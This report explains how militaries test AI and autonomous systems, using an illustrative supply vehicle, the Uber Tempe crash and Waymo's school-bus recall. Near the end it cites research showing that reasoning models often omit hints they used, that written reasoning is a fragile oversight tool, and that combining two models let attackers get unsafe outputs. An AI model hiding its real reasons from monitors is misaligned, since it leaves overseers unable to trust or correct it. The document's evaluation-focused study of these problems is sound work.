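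These rules may also change soon. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI.

A newer rule for weapons that shoot down drones requires those who want another test to justify it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 that forbids the armed services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must also use test results that another service has already accepted. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to reprint the official announcement,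 adds that the ban applies only when the configuration is also the same. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

A rule that requires a new review only after a material change would rightly prevent wasteful reviews of unchanged systems, but it can be hard to decide which changes are material. An engineer can often judge this for a new bracket or battery, but when a black-box component is retrained, testers may not know whether the update has created a new risk until they have run the tests that the rule is meant to avoid.

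The memorandum also allows approvals with a time limit. Richard and colleagues similarly propose that evidence should expire under defined conditions and that a named person or body should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. Officials would then keep renewing the decision to field a system. For the supply vehicle, the test result might lapse when the supplier delivers a new version, at the first snowfall, or when more than 2 per cent of obstacles in the log are of unfamiliar types.

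### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Testers can save some work by using differential testing to find out how often two versions disagree. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if their answers differ, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement.

The camera component outputs either "clear" or "blocked", so the two versions in the earlier example differ on 120 of the 100,000 recorded decisions: 80 errors that the update corrected and 40 that it introduced. An officer can review those 120 in an afternoon. The 20 errors that both versions make are already in the old version's record. The recordings must still represent current conditions, and because the comparison is open-loop, it cannot show where the new version would have steered the vehicle.

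For whole trips, the army could start from its confidence in the old version. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) analyse this approach in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*, and warn that less careful methods give optimistic answers. As a simplified example, suppose that the old version has completed 30,000 trips without a failure, so the army is 95 per cent sure that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. The army is also 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. It can then be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, because the 5 per cent and 10 per cent doubts add up to at most 15 per cent.

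With conservative Bayesian inference, the army can then reach 95 per cent confidence in its actual limit of 1 failure in 1,000 trips after 1,344 trips without a failure, instead of 2,995. This test takes less than three days, so with weekly updates the army would have a finished test of the current version about 62 per cent of the time, instead of 14 per cent.

However, the army would have to justify being 90 per cent sure. Engineers who can read a program may be able to do this by examining the change. For the camera component, the army would have to rely mostly on the supplier's record with earlier updates, which someone would first have to establish by testing. If the army were only 50 per cent sure, it would need about 3,500 trips, more than if it had ignored the old version. The old version also had to stay unchanged for 60 days to complete its 30,000 trips. With weekly updates, no version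 would complete more than 3,500 trips, so the method saves the most testing on components that rarely change.

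## How the conditions compound one another

Each of the six conditions the Department of Defense lists can by itself lengthen the supply vehicle's test. Several usually apply together, and their effects then often multiply.

### The combined calculation

Suppose the army wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips fail in each of 12 groups of conditions: three kinds of weather, by day and by night, on gravel and on mud. (These figures are illustrative, like all those for the vehicle.) A failure-free test of one group takes 2,995 trips, so testing them all takes

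12 × 2,995 = 35,940 trips.

The army's 250 vehicles make 500 trips a day, so testing all 12 groups takes 72 days, compared with six for a single group. If the supplier updates the camera component every month, the army finishes only five groups before the version changes, and it never has complete evidence for the version in service. The army would need 1,198 vehicles to finish the test in 15 days and have 15 days to use the results before the next update.

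Each trip also needs an operator. If one operator can supervise ten trips a day, the test takes 3,594 operator-days, or 50 operators working every day for 72 days.

Even this assumes that the army can test in any weather whenever it wants. If only 1 in 100 trips takes place at night, in fog and on mud, the army would have to wait about 20 months for 2,995 such trips.

A good component would also be very unlikely to pass the whole test. One with half the permitted failure rate has about a 22 per cent chance of getting through one group's test without a failure, but only about a 1 in 64 million chance of getting through all 12. To have an even chance, it could fail on only about 1 trip in 52,000, a failure rate 52 times lower than the army claims. The army could allow one failure in each group, but the test would then be more than 50 per cent longer.

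### When multiplication overstates the burden

The army may not need 12 equally strict claims. If it cares only about the overall share of trips that fail, it can set a looser limit for a rare group. If a group makes up 1 in 100 trips and 1 in 100 of those fail, it adds only 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. Showing that the group meets this looser limit takes 299 trips. The looser limit would be a mistake if an enemy could choose the conditions, or if one unit drove in them every day.

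A single trip can also support several claims. Suppose the army makes separate claims about each kind of weather, each time of day and each surface, but none about their combinations. A trip in rain, at night and on mud then counts towards three claims. The three kinds of weather need 2,995 trips each, or 8,985 in total, which take 18 days. If the army spreads those trips evenly, they also cover both times of day and both surfaces. However, each of the 12 combinations gets only about 749 trips, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 250.

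The contrast is sharper for groups of machines. Using a satellite network as an example, Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that the number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of agents. But the number needed to cover every pair of factor levels grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Going from ten four-level factors to 20 multiplies the number of full combinations by about a million, but 125 well-chosen tests can still cover every pair. These tests can reveal a pair of conditions that always causes a failure, but they are far too few to show that a pair causes one on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips.

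Pooling means treating results from similar conditions as results from one group. If the army could merge its 12 groups into four, it would need 11,980 trips, or 24 days. This assumes that the failure rate is about the same throughout each merged group, which testers cannot check if every group has zero failures. If three groups share 2,995 trips equally, each gets about 998, which alone would support a limit of only about 1 in 333.

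The evidence for pooling therefore has to come from somewhere else. For the brakes, it can come from physics. But the Department of Defense warns that black-box components may have no physics model that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers need to test the whole system comprehensively. Lanus and colleagues describe a method that reduces testing by choosing each test based on earlier results, but it too depends on physical laws or prior experience to extend those results to untested conditions.

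The army could compare a measurement that varies from trip to trip, such as the distance at which the component first reports a rock. Similar distances in drizzle and heavy rain would somewhat support pooling the data from both conditions. They would not rule out a rare failure that happens only in heavy rain, and the army would have to repeat the comparison for each new version of the component.

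### Variable inputs in a dynamic task

The 12 groups describe a trip as if its conditions stayed the same throughout. If conditions can change twice during a trip, there are 12³ = 1,728 sequences, and a separate claim for each would take about 5.2 million trips, or 28 years. Most of those sequences probably make no difference to the component. Engineers could identify the ones that matter if they knew what the component carries over from one stretch of track to the next.

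The component's own actions also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical software agent that tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval force and chooses which radars and other sources to consult. When testers change a condition, the agent may consult different sources, so the change affects both the information it receives and its results. Testers can still set the condition for each trial, but they can no longer be sure that it caused the outcome.

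The same could happen to the supply vehicle. In rain, it might keep closer to the verge, where wet grass hides the rocks. Its higher failure rate would then reflect the rain, the grass and the change of path. Comparing wet trips with dry ones would measure the total effect of rain on that track, but the result might not apply to a track without a verge.

Testers can separate some of these effects by recording every input and replaying a trip with one thing changed. Richard and colleagues recommend recording the source and time of everything an agent receives, and describe tools that replay stored responses instead of live ones. But replay is an open-loop test, so it cannot show which inputs the component would have received after a different decision.

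### Operators, unstable outputs and updates

Difficult inputs can affect operators even when the component's final answer is right. In their air traffic example, Larwood and colleagues trace the controllers' misplaced trust to such inputs. Small changes in the data may keep changing the recommended landing sequence, or data at the edge of the operating envelope may make it unreliable. A test of the software alone might record only a slight loss of accuracy.

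Larwood and colleagues describe a light that is green above 50 per cent and red below, and flickers when the value hovers around 50. A designer could make the light turn red only below 45 and green again only above 55. This would steady the signal but delay some genuine warnings. Whether that is an improvement depends on the operator, so the army would have to test the light and the operator together.

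Updates then limit how much operators can learn. If the camera component makes 50 decisions per trip and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, an operator who supervises ten trips a day encounters about 15 errors in a month, or just over one for each of the 12 groups of conditions. With so few errors, the operator could hardly learn that the component is weak in fog at night before the next version arrives with different weaknesses.

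The tests also have to be done in sequence. Richard and colleagues argue that testers can judge whether operators trust a system appropriately only by comparing that trust with the system's measured performance. The army would first have to measure how the new version performs, then give operators time to get used to it before testing them. Adding more vehicles would shorten the measurement but not the time operators need to learn.

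Approval rates are a poor substitute for such a test. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals become more frequent both when a system improves and when operators get into the habit of approving its output. They advise recording when and why operators reject a recommendation.

### Heavy reliance and rare events

Suppose a wounded soldier is lying on the track on 1 in 10,000 trips, and nothing else on the vehicle can stop it if the camera component misses him. If the component missed him every time, the share of trips that fail would rise by only 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the army's limit. A test of 2,995 ordinary trips would have about a 74 per cent chance of including no trip with a wounded soldier on the track.

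To show that the component misses fewer than 1 wounded soldier in 100, the army needs 299 encounters without a miss. At 500 trips a day, that many encounters would take more than 16 years to occur naturally. If an independent fallback caught nine in ten of the component's misses, the component could miss 1 soldier in 10, and the army would need only 29 encounters without a miss to show that. Those encounters would still take about 19 months, and the army would also have to test the fallback.

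Staging the encounters with a dummy would reduce the wait to days. But the component might recognise a dummy on dry gravel and miss a real person half covered in mud, so testers would again need the larger number of tests to cover the variable inputs. They would then have to repeat the staged tests after each update.

### A review of 240 testing practices

In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, software agents that scan military data and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Two months later, Richard and colleagues published a review of whether existing methods could support such a promise. They examined 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, to work out what each assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue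 that agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | They can divide its behaviour into classes and test samples of each | Two similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
| | They know its inputs when they design the test | It chooses its own sources of information |
| | Its connections to tools and other systems are fixed | It can gain new tools or helper agents after approval |
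| The system is stable | Repeated trials are independent results of one stable process | Small early differences affect every later step, and memory can link trials |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored notes alter its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| | Its objective is fixed | It changes its priorities during the task |
| The system can be judged from its parts | A component works in the whole as it did alone | Each agent receives whatever another agent happens to produce |
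| People can supervise it | An operator understands it and has the authority and time to intervene | It acts faster, and on more things, than one person can follow |

Several rows combine conditions from the Department of Defense's list. An agent that chooses its sources has variable inputs because its task is dynamic, and an agent that stores notes changes faster than its operators can learn. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent recommends moving two military units. One move takes a maintenance unit from one support area to another, while the other leaves the main force unprotected an hour before it attacks. A tester might put both moves in one class and check only one of them.

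Richard and colleagues locate the problem in the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Even a sound test does not support a reasonable claim if the agent in service differs from the one tested. They think narrower claims are still possible, for example that an agent is reliable in one defined role, or that software blocks certain actions until a person authorises them.

The review did not test any agents. It infers the weakening from the properties of agents and descriptions of testing methods, so it does not measure how much any assumption weakens or how often that would change a decision. It covers only public documents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. It identifies human supervision as an obstacle but does not assess the methods for testing it. It also excludes conventional machine learning, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to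 the camera component.

"All eight" is therefore best read as a list of what to check in a particular agent. Designers can restore some assumptions by keeping the agent's tools fixed or resetting its notes. The assumption that a system can be judged from its parts looks harder to restore. The review cites an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. This is strong evidence that combining safe parts can produce an unsafe system, though the attackers chose the combination to cause harm.

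### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the car operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. Further factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

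The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

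A rough calculation from the NTSB's data shows how much the wrong predictions mattered. The car was about 48 metres from the woman when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Ignoring processing delays, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. By the time the software recognised the emergency, the car had only about 22 metres left.

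The table separates the investigators' findings from what they suggest about testing.

| Condition | What the NTSB found | Inference for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Complex and dynamic task | Changes of classification erased the record of the woman's movement | Scoring single classifications would miss the effect on later predictions |
| Human interface | The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds | Tests needed to include operators after long uneventful periods |
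| Variable inputs | The woman was pushing a bicycle, at night, away from a crosswalk | Testing each feature separately might not expose the problem |
| Training data | The design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks | The design had a gap, but this does not show that the training data had the same one |
| Heavy reliance | Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking during automated driving | The operator was the main protection when the software failed |
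| Rapid change | Uber had gone from two operators per car to one the previous autumn | Earlier trips with two people were weak evidence for the new arrangement |

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's records list no earlier crash in which one hit a pedestrian in automated mode. If those trips had been independent trials of one unchanged system, they would have supported an upper limit of about 1 such crash in 16,700 trips. But the change from two operators to one altered the system, and few of the trips can have involved the same combination of circumstances as this crash. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which may have made her more complacent.

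Correcting any one of several weaknesses might have prevented the death. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In Volvo's simulations, the car's original braking system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. However, the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

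These protections also depended on one another. Uber let the software hold back from braking because Uber expected the operator to intervene, but the NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Multiplying the software's failure rate by an alert operator's failure rate would therefore have underestimated the combined failure rate.

Opacity probably played a smaller part. The timeline lists each change of classification but not the reasons for them. However, discarding the woman's earlier positions and delaying the brakes were explicit design choices. Engineers could have found both by reading the design and asking what would happen if the classification kept changing.

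### Waymo and stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its driverless taxis could pass school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo updated the software. This failure differs from the one in Tempe because no operator sat in the car and a car that illegally passes a bus usually does not hit anyone.

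The case suggests that rare events and updates compound each other, although the recall alone does not show which component was at fault. Suppose a fleet meets 200 stopped school buses each school day, and its operator wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters end in a violation. (These figures are illustrative, not Waymo's.) Even if the encounters were independent, the operator would need 2,995 encounters without a violation, which would take 15 school days. If it updated the relevant software every two weeks, it would replace each version before finishing its test. An update released at the start of the summer holidays would meet hardly any school buses until term began.

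## How far looking inside the component helps

If engineers could trace every illegal pass of a school bus to one rule in a car's software, they might not need thousands more encounters to test a correction. They could read the new rule, check which other functions use it, and test a few cases. They can't do this with an opaque component. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers cannot verify how an autonomous system makes decisions from measurements of whole missions alone, because they can neither run every combination of circumstances nor draw a fair sample of them. They therefore want testers to see into the software so that they have better grounds for judging the cases they have not run, even though they still could not test every case.

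The table shows what the supply vehicle's testers would gain if they knew how the camera component decides, and what work would remain.

| Condition | What testers could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Complex and dynamic task | Trace a failed trip to the decision that started it | Deciding which of several reasonable actions was best |
| Dependence on human interfaces | Tell operators when to distrust the component | Finding out whether operators act on the advice |
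| Highly variable inputs | Merge conditions that the component treats alike | Testing each merged group |
| Inadequate training data | Find shortcuts before they cause failures | Collecting the missing data |
| Heavy reliance on the component | Check whether the component and its fallback use the same cues | Meeting the stricter limit on failures |
| Rapid change | See which decisions an update has altered | Inspecting every new version |

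Looking inside the component helps most when testers have to extend their results to situations they have not tried. In the earlier example, the army needed 72 days to test 12 groups of conditions, but would need only 24 if it could merge them into four. Suppose the testers knew that the component finds rocks by their outlines, and that only daylight and visibility affect how well it detects outlines. They could then ignore the difference between gravel and mud, treat rain and fog as one kind of weather, and finish before the next monthly update.

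The surer testers were of the mechanism, the more they could claim. More trips would reduce uncertainty about a merged group's failure rate, but not about whether merging was justified.

Knowing how the component works would help much less with a flock of sheep on the track, because experienced drivers would still disagree about whether to wait or turn back. It would not show whether a tired operator notices a warning, and explanations can make people trust a component too much. It also would not change how often the vehicle fails when the component fails.

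### A model of the system's decisions

In 2020, Porter and colleagues proposed that testers obtain a model of how a system makes decisions, then verify, validate and accredit it, as engineers already do with simulators. This decision model describes which information drives the system's choices and how. It can be incomplete as long as it is precise enough to predict the system's behaviour.

How testers obtain the model depends on the system's design. If the software consists of readable rules in separate modules, they can see from the design which information drives each decision. A single large neural network has no such rules, so testers have to infer the model from its behaviour. In salience mapping, for example, they score each part of an image by how much it influenced the network's answer. Researchers can also link labelled features of images to activity in particular layers of a network,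 but Porter and colleagues said this work was extremely labour-intensive and had mixed success.

Recordings are not enough to test a system that moves, such as a drone that may fly round an unfamiliar object for a better view. A simulator would let the drone choose whether to do so. But to check that the simulator is realistic enough, testers need to know which features of the world matter to the drone, and that is what they wanted to learn from the simulator. Porter and colleagues suggest repeated cycles in which testers use simulation to justify limited live trials, then use the live results to correct both the simulator and the decision model.

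Developers can make testing easier by dividing the work among several small networks that exchange meaningful information. In an example from Porter and colleagues, one network turns pixels into edges, others turn edges into corners, corners into shapes, and shapes into objects, and a final network identifies the objects. Testers still cannot see how each network works, but they can feed it artificial inputs and check its output. They then test progressively longer chains of networks, because errors accumulate from stage to stage, as they do from decision to decision during a trip.

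An expert should next ask whether the strategy the model describes could work at all. If a car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, we know without a trial that it will fail on gravel. An army that discovered this about its supply vehicle could return it to the supplier without running thousands of test trips.

If the strategy looks sound, testers use the model to predict what the system will do and search for situations where the prediction is wrong. They verify that the model explains the system's behaviour and validate it under realistic conditions. Accreditation means a responsible official accepts the model for a stated purpose. Operators and testers may need different models, because an operator has to decide quickly whether to use the system and a tester has to predict results between test points.

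Ordinary trials are a weak check on a decision model. For example, a model might predict that the camera component reports an obstacle exactly when there is one. If the component gets 1 in 1,000 decisions wrong, this model correctly predicts 99.9 per cent of the component's answers but none of its failures. Porter and colleagues advise against tests that cannot distinguish between competing models.

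Such tests can be very efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle recognises stop signs by either colour or shape, that testers consider the two rules equally likely, and that the vehicle follows its rule 95 per cent of the time. If it stops for a red advertising board, the colour rule becomes 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely as the shape rule. If it stops for three different kinds of red board, and the results are independent, the odds rise to 19³, or 6,859 to 1. Thousands of photographs of clean stop signs would leave the odds unchanged. However, the calculation assumes that one of the two rules is correct, and the vehicle may be using one that nobody has thought of.

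Porter and colleagues present a roadmap and do not test the method on a working system. They overstate their case when they argue that the only alternatives are exhaustive testing, which is impossible, and accepting an unknown risk. A failure-free test can put an upper bound on the average failure rate without a decision model, though only for conditions like those of the test.

### Instruments, modules and access rights

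Testers need data from inside the system to build and check decision models. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) define cognitive instrumentation as any measurement of the internal states of the software that makes a system autonomous. They compare it to measuring the temperature or pressure inside a machine. The Department of Defense recommends recording sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings, and how it reached each decision.

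Suppose the supply vehicle hits a rock. Without records, testers would know only that it had crashed. The records might show that the camera component never detected the rock, that the component detected it but the software wrongly predicted a clear path around it, or that the planner continued despite data showing the path was blocked. The supplier might need new photographs in the first case and a different planner in the last.

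Recording can also yield more information from trials without a crash. Suppose the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop, and in 100 trials the component first reports a rock at an average distance of 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 5. If the distances follow a bell curve, only about 1 report in 32,000 would come too late. Testers who only counted failures would need about 95,000 trials without one to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was that low. But the bell curve is an assumption. If the component missed 1 rock in 1,000 entirely, there would be a 90 per cent chance of seeing no misses in 100 trials. Testers would need to know how the component detects rocks to rule out such misses.

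The Department claims that cognitive instrumentation mitigates the black-box problem by revealing how AI algorithms work, but it warns in the same chapter that the records may not make an AI component understandable and that testers may also need explanation tools. For a large network, the warning is more accurate. Haugh and colleagues point out that measurements are not explanations, and that it takes many difficult steps to get from a list of a network's internal weights to the conclusion that it recognises cats by their ears and colouring. Testers can't simply read a complete record because it is too complicated to understand, and a small extract may omit what matters.

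A modular open architecture gives testers places to attach their instruments. Such a system consists of replaceable modules connected through interfaces the government owns, and the Department notes that US law requires the approach. On the supply vehicle, testers could record everything that passes between the camera component and the planner, and reuse their equipment on a competitor's component. They would see the component's direct inputs and outputs, but not its reasoning. Modules can also depend on one another in ways the design doesn't show, so testers still have to test the complete vehicle.

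An open interface is little use if the supplier forbids testers from connecting anything to it. Porter and colleagues want the Pentagon's rights to cover the learning process as well as the software and its data, but they acknowledge that this goes against suppliers' interests and that the Pentagon has usually lost such arguments.

Testers of the camera component might learn more from the training photographs than from the network's parameters. They could search the photographs for red objects other than stop signs and, if they found none, put some on the track. They would also need permission to inspect each new version, because they would learn little about a retrained network from inspecting the original.

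### Do explanations reflect the real causes?

Instruments and access rights are useful only if testers can interpret what they find. One current method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity inside a model into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. They can check an interpretation by strengthening or suppressing the feature and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

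Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that many such interpretations do not yet meet scientific standards. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the effect varies between similar inputs, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour. They cite a feature associated with refusing requests, which researchers had found in a model's activity during chats but which did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

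This is a serious problem for testers, because they want explanations mainly for conditions they have not tested. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a translation model in whose training examples every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit inside the model that responds to every doctor in these examples might represent "doctor" or "male", and it is impossible to tell which from the examples alone. Similarly, a unit that responds to every stop sign in the supplier's photographs might represent the colour or the shape. A tester who looks inside the component using the same photographs cannot tell which.

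Some models are easier to interpret because their developers design them to be. A concept bottleneck model, for example, has to base its answer on concepts that specialists have labelled. Lee and colleagues cite a study of knee X-rays in which experts' corrections significantly improved the results. But the concepts come from experts in one field and do not transfer easily to other tasks.

There is also evidence that internal patterns can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on simple artificial tasks. Several rules fitted the training data perfectly but gave different answers on other inputs, like the colour and shape rules for stop signs. The researchers examined the models' attention patterns, which show how strongly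 a network links different parts of its input. They successfully predicted which rule each model would follow on new data, using only its attention patterns on familiar data.

When the researchers disabled the patterns, they found that some had been suppressing the rule those patterns predicted. A tester can use such a pattern as a warning sign, but a developer who removed it to correct the model might make the problem worse. The result is encouraging for the problem of training data, though the models were small and the tasks artificial. An army testing one camera component would not have hundreds of comparable networks from which to learn what a pattern means.

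*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a more direct approach for language models. Researchers identify the mechanism that a model uses to solve a familiar task, then check whether it uses the same mechanism on a new input. If it does, they predict a correct answer. The study compared its methods with existing ones on five tasks. However, the methods require researchers to have already identified the mechanism, and nobody has identified one in the supply vehicle's camera component.

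Many software agents write out their reasoning before they act. Reading it seems easier than examining their internal states and can help a tester find a problem, but the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the model. Haugh and colleagues warned in 2018 that testers would have to check a system's account of its own reasons against its internal states, and later experiments support this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models questions that included hints to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The absence of a suspicious step in the written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model did not take one.

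Newer models may make this harder. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that developers need ways of auditing models beyond their written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes experts who fear that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design until people cannot read any of a model's reasoning steps. An army that relied on written reasoning to test a model could lose that evidence when the model is updated.

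### Interpretable models or demonstrated performance

Given these difficulties, some researchers would avoid opaque models where mistakes could do serious harm, and others would stop asking for explanations. Rudin (2019) takes the first view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, since one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes that a model must be opaque to be accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based mainly on age and criminal record predicted reoffending about as well as a proprietary tool that American courts used.

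Rudin's case is strongest for data with a few meaningful variables, such as a criminal record. A photograph, by contrast, has millions of pixels that mean little individually. She describes networks whose decisions are easier to follow because they compare parts of an image with typical examples. An army would still have to test whether such a network could recognise rocks as well as the component it uses now.

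London (*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, 2019) defends opaque systems by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium. Medical theories have often been wrong, so London gives more weight to careful trials than to explanations. Krishnan (*Against Interpretability*, 2020) argues that interpretability is a vague goal and usually a means to some other end, such as detecting discrimination. People can often achieve those ends in other ways. For example, an auditor could compare a system's decisions for different groups without knowing how it made them.

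Variable inputs, inadequate training data and rapid change all weaken the case for relying on demonstrated performance, because they make test results a poor guide to performance in use. Aspirin avoids some of these problems because its chemistry is stable and no adversary is trying to make it fail. Heavy reliance on a component calls for a stricter limit on failures, which takes longer to test. A complex task can also lack an agreed measure of performance, though an explanation of the component would not supply one. Dependence on human interfaces, however, supports London and Krishnan's position, because even a transparent system needs trials with people to show how operators will use it.

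Defenders of demonstrated performance have good replies. London wants users to restrict a system to tasks on which it has proved accurate and reliable in trials. An army could similarly approve the supply vehicle only for tested conditions, repeat the tests after updates, and add runtime assurance. Waymo's record also shows that very large amounts of driving can settle some questions, such as whether its taxis injure fewer people, without an explanation of each decision. And explanations are least dependable on unfamiliar inputs, so trusting one there might leave a tester worse off than admitting ignorance.

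Restricting use to tested conditions works only if someone can tell when conditions have changed in a way that matters. For example, if a car relies on a rise at the roadside, approving it only for paved roads in dry weather would not keep it off a dry, paved road beside a cliff.
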